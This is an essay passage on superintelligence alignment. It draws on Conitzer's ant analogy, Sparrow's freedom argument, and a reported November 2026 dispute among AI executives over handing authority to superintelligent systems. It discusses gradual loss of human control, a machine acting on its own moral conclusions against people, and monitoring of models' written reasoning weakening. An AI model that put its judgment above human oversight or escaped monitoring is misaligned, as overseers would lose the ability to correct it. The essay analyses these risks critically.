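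Conitzer thinks it is more realistic to worry about a machine with only some superior abilities. It might suddenly release an organism that killed everyone, yet be unable to develop a new scientific theory or keep itself running for more than a year. Machines that imitated people with little understanding of their own might be similarly dangerous because of their speed and numbers. Researchers might also be thinking of a machine that could build a superintelligence without being one. They could ask it for help, but Conitzer expects it to know about as little as they do about how things look to its successor.

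His remaining candidate is a machine that surpasses people intellectually but has no access to what it is like to be human. It could know all of neuroscience and still not know how embarrassment feels. The comparison with ants is weakest here because humans have experiences of their own, even if they can't imagine an ant's.

The AI systems of late 2026 seem closer to these machines than to the humans in the memoirs. They can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but mathematicians can read the proofs. Alignment methods that depend on people understanding what a machine does may therefore work well for today's systems but fail for later ones.

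### What the ants never had

People make AI, choose its training and leave it a written record of what they value, whereas ants did none of this for humans. Conitzer sets such differences aside, but they affect how much a machine would know about people.

Making something does not guarantee control over it. In an essay quoted in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls AI "more akin to something grown than something made". But engineers choose the training material. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it encounters human concepts from the start. It can read what people have written and argued about justice, grief and boredom, whereas Conitzer's Council has only the ants' behaviour and a few simple messages to go on.

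Some companies also write down the values they want their models to have, as Anthropic does in Claude's constitution. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* reports that Anthropic and a nonprofit organisation brought together around 1,000 Americans to help update it. The article objects that people in such exercises can suggest changes to the machine but are never asked whether anyone should build it, and that the company decides what to do with their suggestions. This is a serious objection to calling the document a record of humanity's own values, because a model that followed it perfectly would be following the values of whoever had the final say over the text.

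A written record can guide action in cases its writers never imagined if it makes clear what a rule is for. The American Bill of Rights of 1791 protects people's "papers" from unreasonable searches. Nobody then had the concept of a mobile phone, but in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest. The judges could see that a phone holds the sort of thing people used to keep in papers. Applying a rule is harder when a new option separates things that had always gone together. If a machine could make an exact copy of a person, the old rules against killing wouldn't settle whether destroying one of the two counts as killing. The people who wrote those rules never had to decide whether they were protecting each living body or the continuation of a person.

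People can describe the option of copying a person, but for options they can't describe, the machine would have to extend human values by itself, much as the Council does. It would have far better evidence than the Council, but that evidence might support several extensions equally well.

Unlike ants, people have the concept of an option they don't understand, so they can give orders that cover all such options. They could tell a machine to do nothing drastic until it has explained the plan to them, or to try any new kind of action on a small scale first. This is a more flexible version of the rule in the fifth memoir, and it has the same drawback, since people would have to go without a cure that nobody could understand. It also relies on the machine to judge what is drastic and to explain honestly. But people can learn, so the rule need not exclude the same things forever.

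### Trust without understanding

A patient with pneumonia wants to breathe properly again, and an antibiotic serves that interest whether or not she knows how it kills bacteria. The fungicide would have served the ants in the same way. Requiring the weaker party to understand the means is therefore a stricter standard than most people apply to their doctors.

The patient has other reasons for trust. She can usually tell whether she is getting better, and hospitals know how earlier patients did. Other doctors understand the treatment and can object to it, and she can refuse it.

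A two-year-old can neither judge nor refuse a vaccination. But most parents love their children, and teachers, doctors and courts can intervene when parents treat a child badly. The child will also grow up and be able to judge what the parents did, which a dog never can. A dog's owner may have it neutered for reasons it can't learn. The dog may still have a very good life if its owner is kind, but it has no way to tell an owner who will always be kind from one who will abandon it next summer.

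People might be in the patient's position with a superintelligence if they could check some of its results, get a second opinion from an independent system, and stop it. Without those safeguards, they would be closer to the dog's position. The superintelligence might still treat them well, but they would have less reason to count on it.

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that people should not want to be the pets of superintelligent computers, even kind ones. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her choices without having to consider her interests, even if that power is never used. Small children are unfree by this standard too, but they grow up, and other adults can hold their parents to account. People under a machine that nobody could overrule would have neither protection. On Sparrow's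 argument, then, even a benevolent machine would take away people's freedom, though they may disagree about whether its benefits would be worth the loss. Somebody dying of cancer might accept it in exchange for a cure.

Whether people can trust a superintelligence's moral judgement depends partly on whether there are moral facts. If there are, Conitzer suggests, a superintelligence is more likely than people to discover them, and it might then be inclined to act on them. But he asks whether people would accept this if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards. If there are no moral facts, the machine couldn't use them to correct a mistake in its instructions. He suggests that aligning a superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving every other problem in philosophy.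 He doesn't take this as a reason to give up, because computer scientists often find good enough solutions to problems they don't expect to solve efficiently in every case.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leading figures at AI companies publicly debated how much people should hand over to superintelligent machines. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios on 25 November that, according to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Those who favour handing over decisions argue that once statistics show driverless cars are safer, people should drive much less. By the same reasoning, they argue, if AI could prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to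 let it would be irrational or even unethical.

Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

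Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his post. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it produces better or faster decisions than democracy. He argued that even if they were right, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and he thought the same argument ruled out government by AI. He distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He had mixed views on automating tasks, and did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build its own successors without meaningful human supervision or understanding. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Axios stood by its report.

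The driving example fits Amodei's distinction quite well. The passenger chooses the destination, nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, and a city can take the cars off the road if the crash figures get worse. A government has to choose its goals as well as pursue them, and people disagree about what would count as achieving them. A record of safe driving is therefore very little evidence about whether a machine should govern.

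But people could also lose control one task at a time. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says that much of the industry silently expects machines to replace humans as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his view that people expect this because it seems inevitable, not necessarily because they think it good. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay giving Ball's own views and not necessarily the company's, explains how it might happen. If AI systems ran a company better without human managers, the managers would have a strong incentive to step back. If this happened throughout the economy, people would lose their dominant place in it without anyone deciding that they should. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, has a similar fear that within twenty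 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science.

Teslo (2026) gives an example of this resignation in *Handing over humanity*. An employee at a large AI company told her that he could see no outcome other than rule by a machine once superintelligence arrived, and that he hoped the machine would be benevolent. He did not prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying.

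Other AI leaders rejected a handover. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he found it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, and he urged the industry to leave its default path. Elon Musk repeated an earlier prediction that people would become "like pet Labradors", though he has also backed technology to help human brains keep up.

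The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that Altman had already argued early in the month that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence, and that this requirement should ultimately limit AI progress. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* quotes his fear that people might cede control, deliberately or by accident, and be unable to recover it. They would then be in the position of a pet, which can't change owners the way a patient can change doctors.

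None of the executives publicly defended letting AI govern. Amodei said his rivals' products automate tasks much as Anthropic's do, and he accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different. The blogger thezvi complains more broadly in *Being Against Handoverism* that AI companies know people don't want a handover to AI but have no better plan for a superintelligence. He thinks every alternative to a handover is at least as bad, except not building a superintelligence.

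On 30 November OpenAI proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI's reason, which is that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This is close to Conitzer's worry, and OpenAI's proposed remedy is to keep people from ever being in the ants' position.

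Setting such a limit requires a way to measure the gap. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI suggests using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity can show that one model predicts better than another, but not how much of either model's behavior people could follow. OpenAI's main criterion for moving past the first threshold is more relevant because it concerns whether people can still monitor a model. They now do this partly by reading the model's written reasoning. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has warned that this may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down.
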